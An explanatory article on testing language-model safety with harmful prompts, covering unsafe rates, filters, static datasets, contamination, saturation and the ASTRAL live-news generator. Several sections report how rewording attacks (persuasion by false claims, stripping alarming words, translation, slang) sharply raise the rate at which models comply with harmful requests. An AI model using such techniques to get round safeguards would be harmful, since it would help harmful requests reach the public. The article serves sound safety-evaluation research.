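# Keeping Safety Tests for Language Models Current: Stale Datasets and Live Web Search

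## How the safety of a language model is tested with prompts

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue or answer whatever a user types. Chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The training that lets a model explain household chemistry also lets it explain poisons, so developers train their models further to refuse certain requests. Safety testing with prompts measures how well this refusal training works. A tester sends the model harmful requests and counts how many it answers. Most testers take the requests from a published list, but some newer tools have a second language model write requests from current news at the time of the test.

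Tests with harmful requests cover only one part of safety. *The Scales of Justitia*, a survey of the field by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), also includes social bias, truthfulness and stability under attack.

### The basic procedure

A *test input* is one prompt, such as "Write an email that tricks people into giving to a fake charity". The tester sends it to the *model under test*, the language model whose safety is in question, and collects the answer. A *judge* then labels the answer safe or unsafe. The judge may be a person or another language model; software testers call it a *test oracle*, their general name for whatever decides if a program's output is correct. Once every answer has a label, the tester works out the *unsafe rate*:

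unsafe rate = (test inputs that drew an unsafe answer) ÷ (all test inputs)

Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful requests to a model. The model refuses 165 and answers 15 with something harmless, such as a warning about charity fraud. The other 20 answers give real help with the harmful purpose, so the unsafe rate is 20 ÷ 200, or 10%.

Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) used a nearly minimal version of this procedure in *SimpleSafetyTests*. They wrote 100 short English requests in five areas of harm, including suicide, fraud and child abuse, and sent them to 15 models. Three trained people labelled each answer, and the majority label was used. All three agreed on 92% of the answers. Without safety instructions, Dolly v2, an open model, answered 69% of the requests unsafely, while Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 gave no unsafe answers. Testers still use this method, although those models are long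 out of date.

A score of zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that it means only that the test found no risk. Even if their 100 prompts were a random sample of all harmful requests, which they are not, a score of zero would be compatible with a true rate of unsafe responses of up to about 3%.

The judge also needs a rule for answers that fall between help and refusal. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) counts an answer as "fulfilment" if it gives substantial help with the request, even if it opens with an apology or an ethical warning. Every other answer counts as a refusal, including one that begins "Sure, here is my response" and then offers nothing useful. The benchmark's score, the fulfilment rate, is the share of requests that a model fulfils.

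The fulfilment rate is close to an unsafe rate but not quite the same, so GPT-4o's rate of 30% does not mean that it is dangerous 30% of the time. The topics tested by Xie and colleagues include legal advice, which most models give freely and many people would not call unsafe. Users of the test can decide for themselves which topics are permissible and disregard them.

### The model and the service around it

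Most people use language models only through services, in which a company has put other software around the model. One example is an *input filter*, which blocks some prompts before they reach the model.

Suppose the invented model above also runs as a service with an input filter, and the filter blocks 80 of the 200 requests, including 14 of the 20 that the bare model answered unsafely. The service then gives 6 unsafe answers, which is 3% of all 200 requests, or 5% of the 120 that got through. The model's own rate is still 10%, but a tester who can only reach the service cannot measure it. Leaving out the blocked requests does not recover the 10% rate, because the filter blocked a larger share of the requests that the model answered unsafely than of the others.

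In January 2025, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues sent 10,080 prompts to a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3-mini, as reported in *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025). The interface returned a "policy violation" error for 4,491 of them (45%). The researchers inferred that a filter was blocking these prompts. They could not switch it off, and they counted every blocked prompt as safe. They say that the result therefore describes OpenAI's whole service and not the model alone. They did not know whether the filter would remain after release, and advised OpenAI to run the blocked prompts again if it was removed.

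This distinction matters most when comparing two models. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) gave the same 1,260 prompts to o3-mini, through OpenAI's interface, and to the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on their own server with no such filter. After checking the flagged answers by hand, they counted 15 unsafe answers from o3-mini (1.19%) and 151 from DeepSeek-R1 (11.98%). But 565 of the prompts apparently never reached o3-mini. If the model would have refused all 565, its own rate on these counts is 1.2%. If it would have answered all of them unsafely, the rate is 46%. Neither extreme is likely, but the data are not enough to narrow the range. Arrieta and colleagues attribute o3-mini's good result to its guardrails. The comparison therefore shows that OpenAI's service was safer than an unfiltered DeepSeek-R1, but it provides very little evidence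 about which model is safer.

Like a filter, a *system prompt* can change the unsafe rate. It is a standing instruction that an operator places ahead of the user's text. When Vidgen and colleagues added one that told the models to avoid harmful content, the average unsafe rate fell from 25% to 16%. The rate for Wizard-Mega, one of the open models, fell from 50% to 15%, while the rate for Dolly v2 rose slightly, from 69% to 73%.

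The right rate to use depends on the question. The service's rate describes the risk that members of the public face, because they use the service. Someone who downloads an open model can run it without a filter or system prompt, and only the bare model's rate is informative for that use.

### Plain requests and engineered prompts

A plain harmful request asks for the harmful thing more or less directly, as an ordinary user might. A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards, often by wrapping the request in elaborate instructions. In *SafetyPrompts*, a 2025 review of public safety datasets, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues count 13 datasets since August 2023 that are meant to draw unsafe answers even from models with safety training. Most of the others use simpler prompts.

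A jailbreak test measures how much effort an attacker needs, while a plain test measures what happens when nobody makes that effort. Röttger and colleagues worry that the growing attention to jailbreaks leaves out vulnerable people who use a model without any ill intent. Vidgen and colleagues concede that real users may not often type requests as blunt as those in their plain test. Tests that draw on current news are mostly plain tests, since they add a recent subject to a request rather than a trick. The distinction is not sharp, though, as the effect of persuasion discussed below shows.

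### Two static datasets: BeaverTails and SORRY-Bench

A *static dataset* is a published list of test inputs that testers reuse unchanged. Two static datasets supply much of the material for newer tests based on the news.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of 333,963 entries covering 14 categories of harm, from animal abuse to terrorism. Each entry is one person's label for a question together with its answer. The dataset has 16,851 different questions, with about six answers to each and an average of 3.34 labels for each question-answer pair. People often misread the total number of entries; Arrieta and colleagues, for example, describe it as the number of prompts. The questions come largely from a collection that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies. A pair counts as safe only if the labeller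 finds it free of risk in all 14 categories, and about 55% of the entries are labelled "unsafe".

Ji and colleagues made BeaverTails mainly to help developers train safer models. A tester who uses it as a static dataset keeps the questions, discards the stored answers and collects new answers from the model under test. The categories are uneven in size, with several making up less than 6% of the unsafe entries each, so a tester who samples questions at random will mostly test the large categories.

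Xie and colleagues built SORRY-Bench to avoid that kind of imbalance. When they sorted ten earlier datasets by topic, they found that self-harm appeared about a third as often as fraud. Their own list has 44 topics with exactly 10 requests each, 440 in all. They then reworded every request in 20 ways, which gives another 8,800 prompts: six writing styles (slang or misspelling, for example), five persuasion techniques, four codes and ciphers, and five languages other than English. The subject of each request stays the same, so any change in the score comes from the rewording, or from errors by the judge. For two of the models they tested, some of the changes were these:

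| Form of the request | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording (fulfilment rate) | 30% | 35% |
| As a question | +2 points | −1 |
| Slang | +12 | +9 |
| Technical terms | +19 | +10 |
| Tamil translation | +1 | +34 |
| Persuasion by a false claim | +65 | +45 |
| Atbash cipher (reversed alphabet) | −30 | −35 |

In the persuasion row, GPT-4o went from fulfilling fewer than a third of the requests to fulfilling about 95% of them, with no change of subject. Some of that increase may come from judging errors, since Xie and colleagues note that answers to persuasive prompts can look helpful without containing any help. Even so, a technique this strong is hard to call plain asking, though anyone could use it without technical skill. Low scores in the cipher row reflect a lack of ability rather than caution, because most models could not read the coded requests and produced nonsense,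 which counts as refusal.

### How many datasets exist, and how few developers use

Röttger and colleagues found 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024, 112 of them intended only for evaluation. Fifty-nine of the 144 appeared in 2024, but 34 of those 59 took some or all of their content from older datasets, so the number of datasets overstates the supply of new prompts.

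Developers reported results on few of the available open safety datasets. Röttger and colleagues examined the top 50 entries on a popular model leaderboard in July 2024, which covered 29 model releases. In their release documents, developers reported safety results for 16 of the 29 releases, including results on at least one open dataset for 13. They used only 14 open datasets in total, six of them just once, and the five most popular dated from 2020 or 2022. For 11 of the 16 releases with safety results, developers relied at least partly on private data that outsiders cannot inspect.

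According to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's AI Index, almost all leading developers publish results on capability tests, but reporting on safety and related tests remains sparse. AI News, reporting on the chapter, adds that only one model in the Index's table, Claude Opus 4.5, had results on more than two of the tests that the Index tracks. Developers do test privately, so the lack of published, comparable results does not necessarily mean a lack of testing, though the effect for outsiders is much the same.

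### Live generation, fresh content and fresh wording

Static datasets become less useful with age, partly because developers may train new models on them and partly because the world changes. The main alternative is *live test generation*, in which a language model called the *generator* writes new test inputs at testing time from sources that change, such as the news. *ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) describes such a tool, which also produced the prompts in both o3-mini studies. The tool takes its 14 harm categories from BeaverTails and its writing styles and persuasion techniques from SORRY-Bench, and it gives the generator material in three ways.

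*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) means supplying a language model with retrieved documents before it writes. In ASTRAL the documents are old prompts, 20 for each harm category, all of which had drawn unsafe answers from GPT-3.5. *Few-shot prompting* means including a few worked examples in the prompt. ASTRAL gives its generator three for each writing style and persuasion technique. *Search grounding* means giving the generator current web search results to base its test inputs on. Search grounding is also a form of retrieval, but Ugarte and colleagues use "RAG" to mean the fixed store of old prompts, so a version of ASTRAL with RAG alone does not use current news.

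The generated test inputs can be new in two ways. *Fresh content* is an event, person, substance or law that older test inputs could not have mentioned. *Fresh wording* is a new phrasing of a request on an old subject. For example, rewriting the earlier prompt about a fake charity email in slang gives it only fresh wording, while adding the name of last week's flood to the original gives it only fresh content. A generator that uses the news and writes in slang changes both at once. Ugarte and colleagues print one such prompt, which asks in heavy slang about the candidates' standing in the 2024 US election.

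Testers need to separate the effect of a prompt's subject from the effect of its wording. SORRY-Bench shows that wording alone can change a score substantially, even when the subjects stay the same. If prompts from a live generator draw more unsafe answers than prompts from BeaverTails do, the cause may be the recent news in them, or it may be the slang and appeals to authority in their wording. To find out which, a tester has to change one while holding the other fixed.

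## Why fixed safety datasets go stale

Whether a tester needs new content or only new wording depends on why the old dataset went stale. Its subjects may have aged, developers may have trained models on its prompts, or almost every model may now score close to the maximum. Papers on safety testing tend to list these problems together as reasons to replace old data, but only ageing subjects call for current news.

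### Ageing subjects

People who write a safety dataset can only include harms they know about at the time. A fixed dataset therefore misses later changes in drugs, scams, politicians and laws. The unsafe rate doesn't show this gap, because the model is never tested on the missing subjects.

The most concrete evidence is a word count by Ugarte and colleagues, who found fentanyl in only 1 of 839 drug-related entries in BeaverTails. Most of the entries concerned older drugs such as cocaine and methamphetamine. BeaverTails repeats each question with different answers and labels, so the 839 entries may amount to far fewer separate questions, but a single mention is still very little.

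Few BeaverTails questions mention fentanyl. This is a better example of a dataset that was narrow from the start than of prompts becoming obsolete, which is how Ugarte and colleagues present it. The questions come largely from a collection released in 2022, when fentanyl had already been the main cause of overdose deaths in the United States for several years, so their writers could have asked about it. A careful editor could have filled the gap in 2023 without any search tool. The absence of a drug that first reached the market in 2024 would be a true case of ageing, because no editor in 2023 could have included the drug.

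Newer datasets often inherit the coverage of older ones, so a dataset published in 2025 can test much the same subjects as one from 2022. In *SafetyFlow*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) checked four safety datasets for overlapping prompts and found that more than 30% of each was redundant, including more than half of S-Eval. Their own dataset took 47.6% of its raw material from existing datasets.

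Some developers update their tests piecemeal. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that the company extended its tests to more policy areas and replaced a small subset of the prompts to keep up with changes in its policies. New laws can also create categories of harm that an older list lacks. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) describes a test that adds these categories as governments define them.

Apart from the fentanyl count, the claim that safety datasets go stale rests more on plausibility than on measurement. A stronger study would list the drugs, scams and events that did harm in a given year and count how many appear in any of a dataset's prompts. Among the missing subjects, it would also need to separate those that arose after the dataset was published from those its compilers overlooked.

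### Test prompts in the training data

*Contamination* is the presence of test items in a model's training data. A model trained on the questions and answers from a mathematics test can repeat the answers without working anything out. But training on a bare list of harmful requests from a safety test would not teach a model how to respond, because the desired response to most of them is a refusal and the list contains no refusals to copy. BeaverTails does include answers, but more than half of its entries are labeled "unsafe", so training on the raw data might even teach the wrong response.

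Test prompts are more likely to enter a model's training data through refusal training, in which developers collect harmful requests, pair them with acceptable responses and train the model on the pairs. Ugarte and colleagues warn that published prompts can end up in the safety training of new models and then stop being useful as tests.

Training a model on a published safety dataset makes the dataset a misleading test only if the training has a narrow effect. Suppose a developer trains a model on 400 published requests about fraud. If the model learns to refuse only those requests and close copies of them, testing it on the same requests makes it look safer than it is. If it learns to refuse requests for help with fraud in general, the low unsafe rate is accurate, and the training has made the model safer. To tell which happened, a tester needs unpublished requests on the same subjects and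 of the same difficulty. The difference between the unsafe rates on the two sets shows how much the published set understates the model's unsafe rate.

Direct measurements of overlap are rare because they require access to the training data. *PsychoSafe* (2026), which trained models to refuse in a psychologically informed way, checked its own training data and found 37 of SORRY-Bench's 440 original requests, about 8%. Both collections drew on the same public datasets, so they could overlap without any copying from SORRY-Bench. The researchers removed the 37 requests and all reworded versions of them before testing.

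Outsiders cannot make this check on most commercial models. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) explains that developers of closed models do not disclose their training data, so researchers have to infer exposure from the model's behaviour. Some methods use the probability a model assigns to a text, but this signal is often too weak to show whether a modern model was trained on that text. The paper distinguishes memorising a text from exposure to related material, which can also raise scores and is even harder to detect.

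Researchers therefore tend to compare scores on public prompts with scores on new ones. Young (2025) made this comparison for ten guardrail models, which serve as input filters, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Qwen3Guard-8B gave the right verdict on 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the 145 new prompts Young wrote. The gap for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was only 6.5 points.

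Contamination is a possible cause, as Young suggests, but he did not examine any training data. The new prompts also differ in kind from the public ones. More than half present the harmful request as research or ordinary business, so a filter might miss them simply because they are harder to recognise. The ten filters varied widely, which is some evidence that difficulty is not the whole explanation, although differences in their design could also account for the variation.

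*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger gap for a filter called protectai-v2. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 prompts published after the filter's release. A score of zero means the filter caught none of the harmful prompts. This might be because the filter had memorised public examples, or because it was designed for another type of attack.

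The 200 "unseen" prompts came from JailbreakBench, which Young had counted among the public sources. Both choices are defensible, because whether a prompt is unseen depends on the model and its training date. But both studies are about filters, and neither reports how contaminated the models behind those filters are.

### Refusals tied to familiar words

A model that has learned refusals too narrowly may be reacting to vocabulary. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that two widely used static datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, both depend heavily on words with obvious criminal or shocking associations, which people with real harmful intent would rarely use. They then rewrote the requests to remove these cues while keeping the harmful purpose, and sent both versions to ten models. On AdvBench, the average unsafe rate rose from 3.86% for the original requests to 87.54% for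 the rewritten ones. On HarmBench, the original requests drew unsafe answers 10.55% of the time and the rewritten ones 79.10%. The rise was even larger on StrongREJECT, a dataset they had not used when designing the rewriting, where the rate was 3.54% before the changes and 88.06% after them.

These effects are very large. If the models had been responding mainly to the purpose of a request, the missing words should have made little difference. Research on the opposite error also suggests that models react to wording more than purpose. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reviews several studies in which models refused harmless requests because of harmful-looking words.

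Golchin and Wetter's experiment supports the claim that a model can have a low unsafe rate on these datasets and a very high one on requests with the same purpose. It does not measure contamination, however. Alarming vocabulary is common to most lists of harmful requests, so a model could learn to rely on it without any training on AdvBench itself. Part of the rise in the unsafe rate may also come from the rewriting, which changed more than single words in some requests.

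Other evidence suggests that ordinary rewording has much less effect. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested seven models on 200 HarmBench requests, each translated into 60 languages in one main version and several paraphrases. For six of the seven models, the paraphrases drew fewer unsafe answers overall than the main version. On another dataset, WildGuard, paraphrasing had raised the rate of unsafe answers. The paper's explanation is that a HarmBench request is one direct sentence, which a paraphrase mostly restates.

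The two results are compatible if rewording matters mainly when it removes the alarming words. A paraphrase of a blunt request is usually still blunt. SORRY-Bench fits this reading, since turning its requests into questions hardly changed the rates. The translated test is weak evidence about memorisation in any case, because even the main versions no longer used the published English wording.

Averages can also hide failures on individual requests. Three of the seven models gave an unsafe answer to at least one variant of every request that they refused in its original form. Each request had several hundred variants, so this result reflects what a persistent user could get more than what happens in typical use.

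A tester who sees the unsafe rate rise after rewording should check the individual prompts before blaming memorisation. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), a study of factual questions, found that models sometimes answer the original correctly and fail on a paraphrase, but in many cases do the reverse. Memorisation would mainly cause failures on the new wording. If 30 prompts change from safe to unsafe after rewording and 27 change from unsafe to safe, most of the changes are due to instability, and the net rise of three unsafe responses is not a sign of contamination.

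Rewording test questions may not completely remove the effects of contamination either. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025), researchers trained two models that handle images and text on paraphrases of test questions, chosen to share as few word sequences as possible with the originals. The models still scored higher on the original questions. They had learned something beyond exact wording, so training on published questions could presumably raise scores on new paraphrases too. These questions had correct answers, so it is uncertain whether the result applies to tests of refusals.

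In *SDEval*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) propose automatically altering contaminated safety tests that combine images and text. Their tool paraphrases the text, adds typing errors, mixes languages and edits the pictures. These changes lowered the safety score of one model, InternVL-3-78B, by nearly 10 points. They conclude that the alterations relieve the leakage problem, but they did not measure leakage. Several of the alterations are also tricks that people use to get round safeguards, so scores would probably have fallen even for a model that had never seen the original test.

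A safer remedy is to write new requests on the same subjects from scratch and keep some of them unpublished, although outsiders cannot inspect a private test. The new requests don't need to cover recent events. A new request about cocaine checks for contamination as well as one about a drug discovered last month, and in some respects better, because the subject has stayed the same.

### Scores near the ceiling

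A test is *saturated* when nearly all models score near the maximum, so it no longer separates them. This can happen without ageing or contamination, because developers keep improving their refusal training while the prompts stay equally difficult. Even an unpublished test on current subjects will saturate if its prompts are easy enough.

OpenAI's in-house test of harmful requests went stale in this way. The *o1 System Card* (December 2024) described both GPT-4o and the new o1 models as performing "close to perfectly" on it. OpenAI's later *GPT-5* system card called the test "relatively saturated" and said that it was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety and that the company planned to stop publishing the results.

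Anthropic's scores have climbed in a similar way. Claude Opus 4 gave harmless responses to 97.27% of harmful requests, and Claude Opus 4.1 to 98.76%. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* gives 99.78% for Claude Opus 4.5 and calls the evaluation saturated. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 still describes the rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests as high.

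Public tests show the same pattern. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) report in *SSP-Bench* that mean safety accuracy has reached at least 99% in one static framework and 97.5% in another. They argue that at such scores, the remaining differences between models are little more than measurement noise.

A short calculation shows how large the noise is. Suppose two models each answer 500 test inputs. Model A gives 5 unsafe answers and model B gives 10, so A scores 99% and B scores 98%. If the 500 inputs are a random sample of possible requests, the standard error of each rate, which is the typical size of the chance variation from one sample to another, is

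standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the unsafe rate and n the number of test inputs. This gives:

- Model A: √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 500) = 0.44 percentage points
- Model B: √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 500) = 0.63 percentage points
- The difference between them: √(0.44² + 0.63²) = 0.77 percentage points

The usual 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, or 1.5 points here, so the measured gap of 1 point is compatible with anything from B being half a point safer to A being two and a half points safer. Each model would have to answer about 1,130 inputs for a one-point gap at this level to just exceed the margin. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, the test would need about 2,300 inputs per model.

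Testers can do somewhat better by giving both models the same inputs and comparing the results input by input. The difference is easiest to detect if B fails on all 5 of the inputs that A fails on, plus 5 more. Only those 5 extra inputs separate the models, and A does better on all of them. If the models were equally safe, each of these inputs would be like a coin toss, and five tosses come out all heads or all tails one time in 16, or about 6% of the time. That is still above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

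Real datasets are often worse than the calculation assumes, because their prompts are not independent. Golchin and Wetter found that more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were near-identical to at least one other. A model that fails on one of several near-copies will tend to fail on the rest, so the 520 prompts carry less information than 520 independent ones would. Judge errors add to the problem, since a judge that wrongly labels 1% of safe answers as unsafe would add about 5 false failures to each model's count, as many as A had in total.

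Many test designers do not report such margins. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They also warn against defining saturation by a fixed score, because a test can stop separating the leading models well below 100%, and whether it has depends on which models a tester wants to compare. One study in their survey rated 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. The rate was only modestly higher for older benchmarks, at 54.5% for those more than five years old and 42.9% for those less than two years old. With so few benchmarks in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

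A small gap between scores near the maximum can reflect a real difference. Anthropic gave margins of ±0.29 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and ±0.43 for Claude Opus 4, which combine to about 0.52. The measured gap of 1.49 points is nearly three times that. It means that Opus 4.1 gave fewer than half as many unsafe answers as Opus 4, which could matter a great deal in a service with millions of users. With enough prompts, a test can still measure small differences on easy requests, but the results are weak evidence of how the models would handle difficult ones.

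Once models saturate a safety test, testers need harder prompts, which need not be about anything recent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* system card describes the replacement for the company's saturated test as deliberately difficult and built around cases that existing models had not handled ideally. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 also includes new, harder safeguard tests.

Deniz and colleagues found that harder prompts can reveal a safety gap between models that barely shows on static tests. On the static tests, the smallest model in Google's Gemma-3 family scored 93.3% for safety and the largest 92.2%, a gap of 1.1 points. On newly generated prompts, the smallest scored 93.8% and the largest 85.5%, a gap of 8.3 points. In the examples they examined from a separate set of attacks, the larger model often gave an ethical warning and then supplied the harmful content in full.

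Part of that wider gap arises because Deniz and colleagues favoured prompts on which other models disagreed. Zhu and colleagues went further and kept only prompts that drew an unsafe answer from a random group of models. Such selection is a sensible way to compare models, but it changes the meaning of the unsafe rate. A rate of 30% on prompts picked for their difficulty does not mean that a model answers 30% of ordinary harmful requests.

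### Matching the cure to the cause

Testers can often find out which problem they have by comparing results on different sets of prompts:

| Pattern of results | Likely problem | Cure |
|---|---|---|
| Safe on old subjects, unsafe on new subjects in the same wording | Ageing subjects | Fresh content |
| Safe on published prompts, unsafe on new prompts of similar difficulty about the same subjects | Contamination, or refusals tied to familiar words | Fresh wording, unpublished prompts |
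| Nearly all models safe on nearly all prompts | Saturation, or models that really are safe on such requests | Harder prompts |

In practice, one fix can address more than one of these problems. A generator that uses last week's news writes prompts that no model can have memorised, and some of them will also be harder than the old ones. A tester who wants to measure the effect of the news then has to account for difficulty as well as wording. If contamination is the only problem, rewriting the old list could give the same benefit with less work, and the results would be easier to compare over time.

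All three fixes also become less effective over time. News becomes old, developers can train on new prompts once someone publishes them, and models improve until they do well on the harder tests. OpenAI has already replaced one set of prompts for this last reason.

### Whether refusals carry over to new subjects

One objection is that even subjects that change over time may not need fresh test content. A model that has learned to refuse requests for help with making cocaine may also refuse requests about a drug that appeared last year, because it has learned something about illegal drugs in general. The old list of prompts would then give roughly the right unsafe rate without mentioning the new drug, and BeaverTails' neglect of fentanyl would be a harmless flaw.

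SSP-Bench provides some evidence that old prompts are a fairly good guide to which models will do better on new ones. Deniz and colleagues ranked models on static tests and on new prompts based on records of real AI incidents. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. For the seven static tests that measure refusals, τ was 0.67, so about five in six pairs of models were in the same order. τ fell to −0.016 when the static average also included two tests that check a model's output for offensive language, but those tests don't measure refusals.

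Some models scored about as well on the new prompts as on the static tests, while others scored much lower. GPT-5 mini scored 95.6% on the static tests and 96.9% on the new prompts, and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 99.3% on both. GPT-4o fell from 97.3% to 68.0%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 93.1% to 55.5%. Deniz and colleagues had selected the new prompts partly for difficulty, so some fall was to be expected. However, they used other models to make the selection, so it doesn't easily explain why GPT-4o's score fell and GPT-5 mini's did not. The simplest reading is that refusals carry over to new prompts well in some models and badly in others. *AIR-BENCH Live* reports a similar pattern. Its modernised prompts were harder on average than the originals, and the largest falls were among the models that were already more willing to comply.

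Training a model to refuse some kinds of unsafe request can make it less cautious about others. *PsychoSafe* reports a small experiment in which fine-tuning worked on the kinds of request it covered, but the share of unsafe requests the model refused in XSTest, a separate test, fell from 59.0% to 17.0%. The fine-tuning dataset was specialised, though, and large developers train on a much wider range of harms, so their models should generalise better.

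None of these comparisons settles the objection, because in each the new prompts differ from the old ones in more than their subject. The objection is also more plausible for some harms than for others. A request to make a new drug looks much like a request to make an old one, but a model may need to know what happened in last week's election to recognise that a requested story about it is false.

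A decisive test would change only the subject of the request. The tester would write pairs of requests with identical wording, one about a long-established drug and the other about a drug that became known after the old dataset appeared, and send both to the same version of each model. The same judge would label all the answers without knowing which group they came from. If the unsafe rate were 5% for the old drugs and 10% for the new, about 430 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fewer might be enough because the paired wording removes some of the variation.

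Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. Some requests should name old but rarely mentioned drugs, because a model might respond badly to any unfamiliar name, new or old. The tester should also ask each model a harmless question about every drug to check whether the model knows it. A model that has never encountered the new drug may have no specific help to give, so its safe answers would reflect ignorance, as they did for the ciphers in SORRY-Bench. Such a model could become unsafe if it had its own search tool.

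If the rates were about equal for drugs that the model knows, the old list would be good enough for that subject, and testers could save fresh content for subjects where the rates differ. A later section examines an ablation by Ugarte and colleagues that adds web search to their generator. The ablation is close to this design, but a generator that receives news articles may change its wording as well as its subject.

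## How a search tool puts recent news into a test prompt

Researchers at Mondragon University and the University of Seville published ASTRAL, the live test generator introduced above, in January 2025. Recent news is only one part of its prompts. ASTRAL also sets each prompt's type of harm, writing style and persuasion technique before the generator writes it.

### A grid of 420 combinations

To avoid the imbalance of most static datasets, Ugarte and colleagues start with three lists. The first has 14 categories of harm. The second has six writing styles: slang, uncommon dialects, technical terms, role-play, misspellings and questions. The third has five persuasion techniques: evidence, expert endorsement, endorsement by an authority, logical appeal, and misrepresentation (stating something false as fact). The researchers cross the lists in a grid, which they call a *coverage matrix*. Each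 cell combines one item from each list, such as financial crime, in slang, with an expert endorsement.

The grid has 14 × 6 × 5 = 420 cells, so with three prompts per cell a full run has 1,260 test inputs. Every category gets 90 of them, every style 210 and every technique 252. The program works through the grid like this:

1. Take the next cell and ask the generator for a prompt with that category, style and technique.
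2. Send the prompt to the model under test and collect the answer.
3. Ask the judge, also a language model, for a verdict.
4. Save the prompt, the answer and the verdict.
5. Repeat until the cell has its three prompts, then move on.

The published algorithm sends the generator's text to the model under test without checking it first, so a prompt may be off topic or ask for nothing harmful.

The grid grows quickly when testers add features: adding five languages would turn 420 cells into 2,100. Ugarte and colleagues therefore allow *pairwise* combination, a standard software testing method in which every pair of values must appear together in at least one cell, but not every trio. Each category must appear with each style and each technique, and each style with each technique.

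For ASTRAL's three lists, 84 cells are enough. Fewer would not do, because each of the 14 × 6 = 84 pairings of a category with a style needs its own cell. To fill in the techniques, number the items on each list from 0 and use this rule:

technique = remainder of (category + style) ÷ 5

For any one category, the remainder takes all five values as the style number runs from 0 to 5, so each category is paired with every technique. Each style is also paired with every technique as the category number runs from 0 to 13. With three prompts per cell, the test set has 252 inputs instead of 1,260. If the tester added the five languages, a similar rule would still cover every pair in 84 cells.

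The smaller grid contains only one in five of the possible trios, so it can miss a weakness that appears only when, say, a weapons prompt combines role-play with a false fact. It also leaves only 18 prompts per category. If a model answers all 18 safely, its true unsafe rate in that category could still be as high as about 15%, even if the prompts were a random sample. With 90 safe answers, that upper limit is about 3%. Ugarte and colleagues used the full grid in their experiments.

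Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), a rival team at BMW and the Technical University of Munich, object in *STELLAR* to the size of the coverage matrix. They calculate that eight features with five values each would give over 390,000 combinations, which would take more than 20 days at five seconds per test. The objection is fair for a full grid, but a few dozen combinations can cover every pair of values for the same eight features. Their own safety test has eight features and only 5,600 combinations, which would take about eight hours at the same speed.

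### What the generator has to work with

ASTRAL's generator is GPT-3.5. Ugarte and colleagues run it through OpenAI's Assistants interface, which lets developers attach documents and tools to a model.

One of the generator's attachments is a store of 280 old prompts that had drawn unsafe answers from GPT-3.5. Ugarte and colleagues took them from BeaverTails and verified them by hand, expecting the generator to learn what successful prompts look like. New prompts modelled on the store may therefore exploit GPT-3.5's weaknesses better than those of other models, and GPT-3.5 was also one of the seven models tested. The stored prompts cover subjects no more recent than BeaverTails.

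The generator bases its wording on worked examples of each style and technique, which come from SORRY-Bench. Ugarte and colleagues print the template for this request. It contains a description and examples of the style, then the same for the technique, and ends with an instruction to write a number of unsafe prompts in the given category that combine the two.

The template doesn't mention news, a search or a date, so any instruction to look for recent events must be elsewhere, perhaps in the assistant's standing instructions or the search tool's description. Ugarte and colleagues print neither. The exact instruction could matter a great deal, since "Write a harmful request that involves a recent event" and "search for news about this category" would probably produce quite different prompts.

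The generator also writes one prompt per call in the algorithm, but a variable number per call in the template. If GPT-3.5 writes all three prompts for a cell in one reply, all three may be based on the same article.

### The search call

GPT-3.5 cannot browse the web by itself, so Ugarte and colleagues give it access through *function calling*, which lets a language model request actions from other software. The developer describes a function to the model, in this case a web search through a commercial service called Tavily, and lists the inputs the function needs. The model can then reply with a structured request that names the function and fills in the inputs, such as a search query. The surrounding program runs the search and adds the results to the prompt, and the model then writes its reply.

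With this method the model normally composes the query itself, and it can usually skip the search altogether. GPT-3.5 therefore probably chose the search terms in ASTRAL, but Ugarte and colleagues do not confirm it in their paper. The description of the tool that Ugarte and colleagues published for a software-testing conference in June 2025 does not settle the question either. Between them, the two papers document the search step as follows:

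| Detail | Documentation |
|---|---|
| Search service | Tavily, which the assistant calls as a function |
| Author of the search query | Not stated, but probably GPT-3.5 |
| Whether every prompt involves a search | Not stated |
| Number and length of the results | Not stated |
| Age limit for the results | None given beyond "the most recent news" |
| What the program saves | Prompt, answer and verdict |

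The code is public, so a tester can inspect how the function works. But the tester cannot tell from the code which articles GPT-3.5 was given when it wrote a particular prompt in November 2024. That would take a log of each query, its results and their dates. The published algorithm saves none of these, although such a log would be easy to keep.

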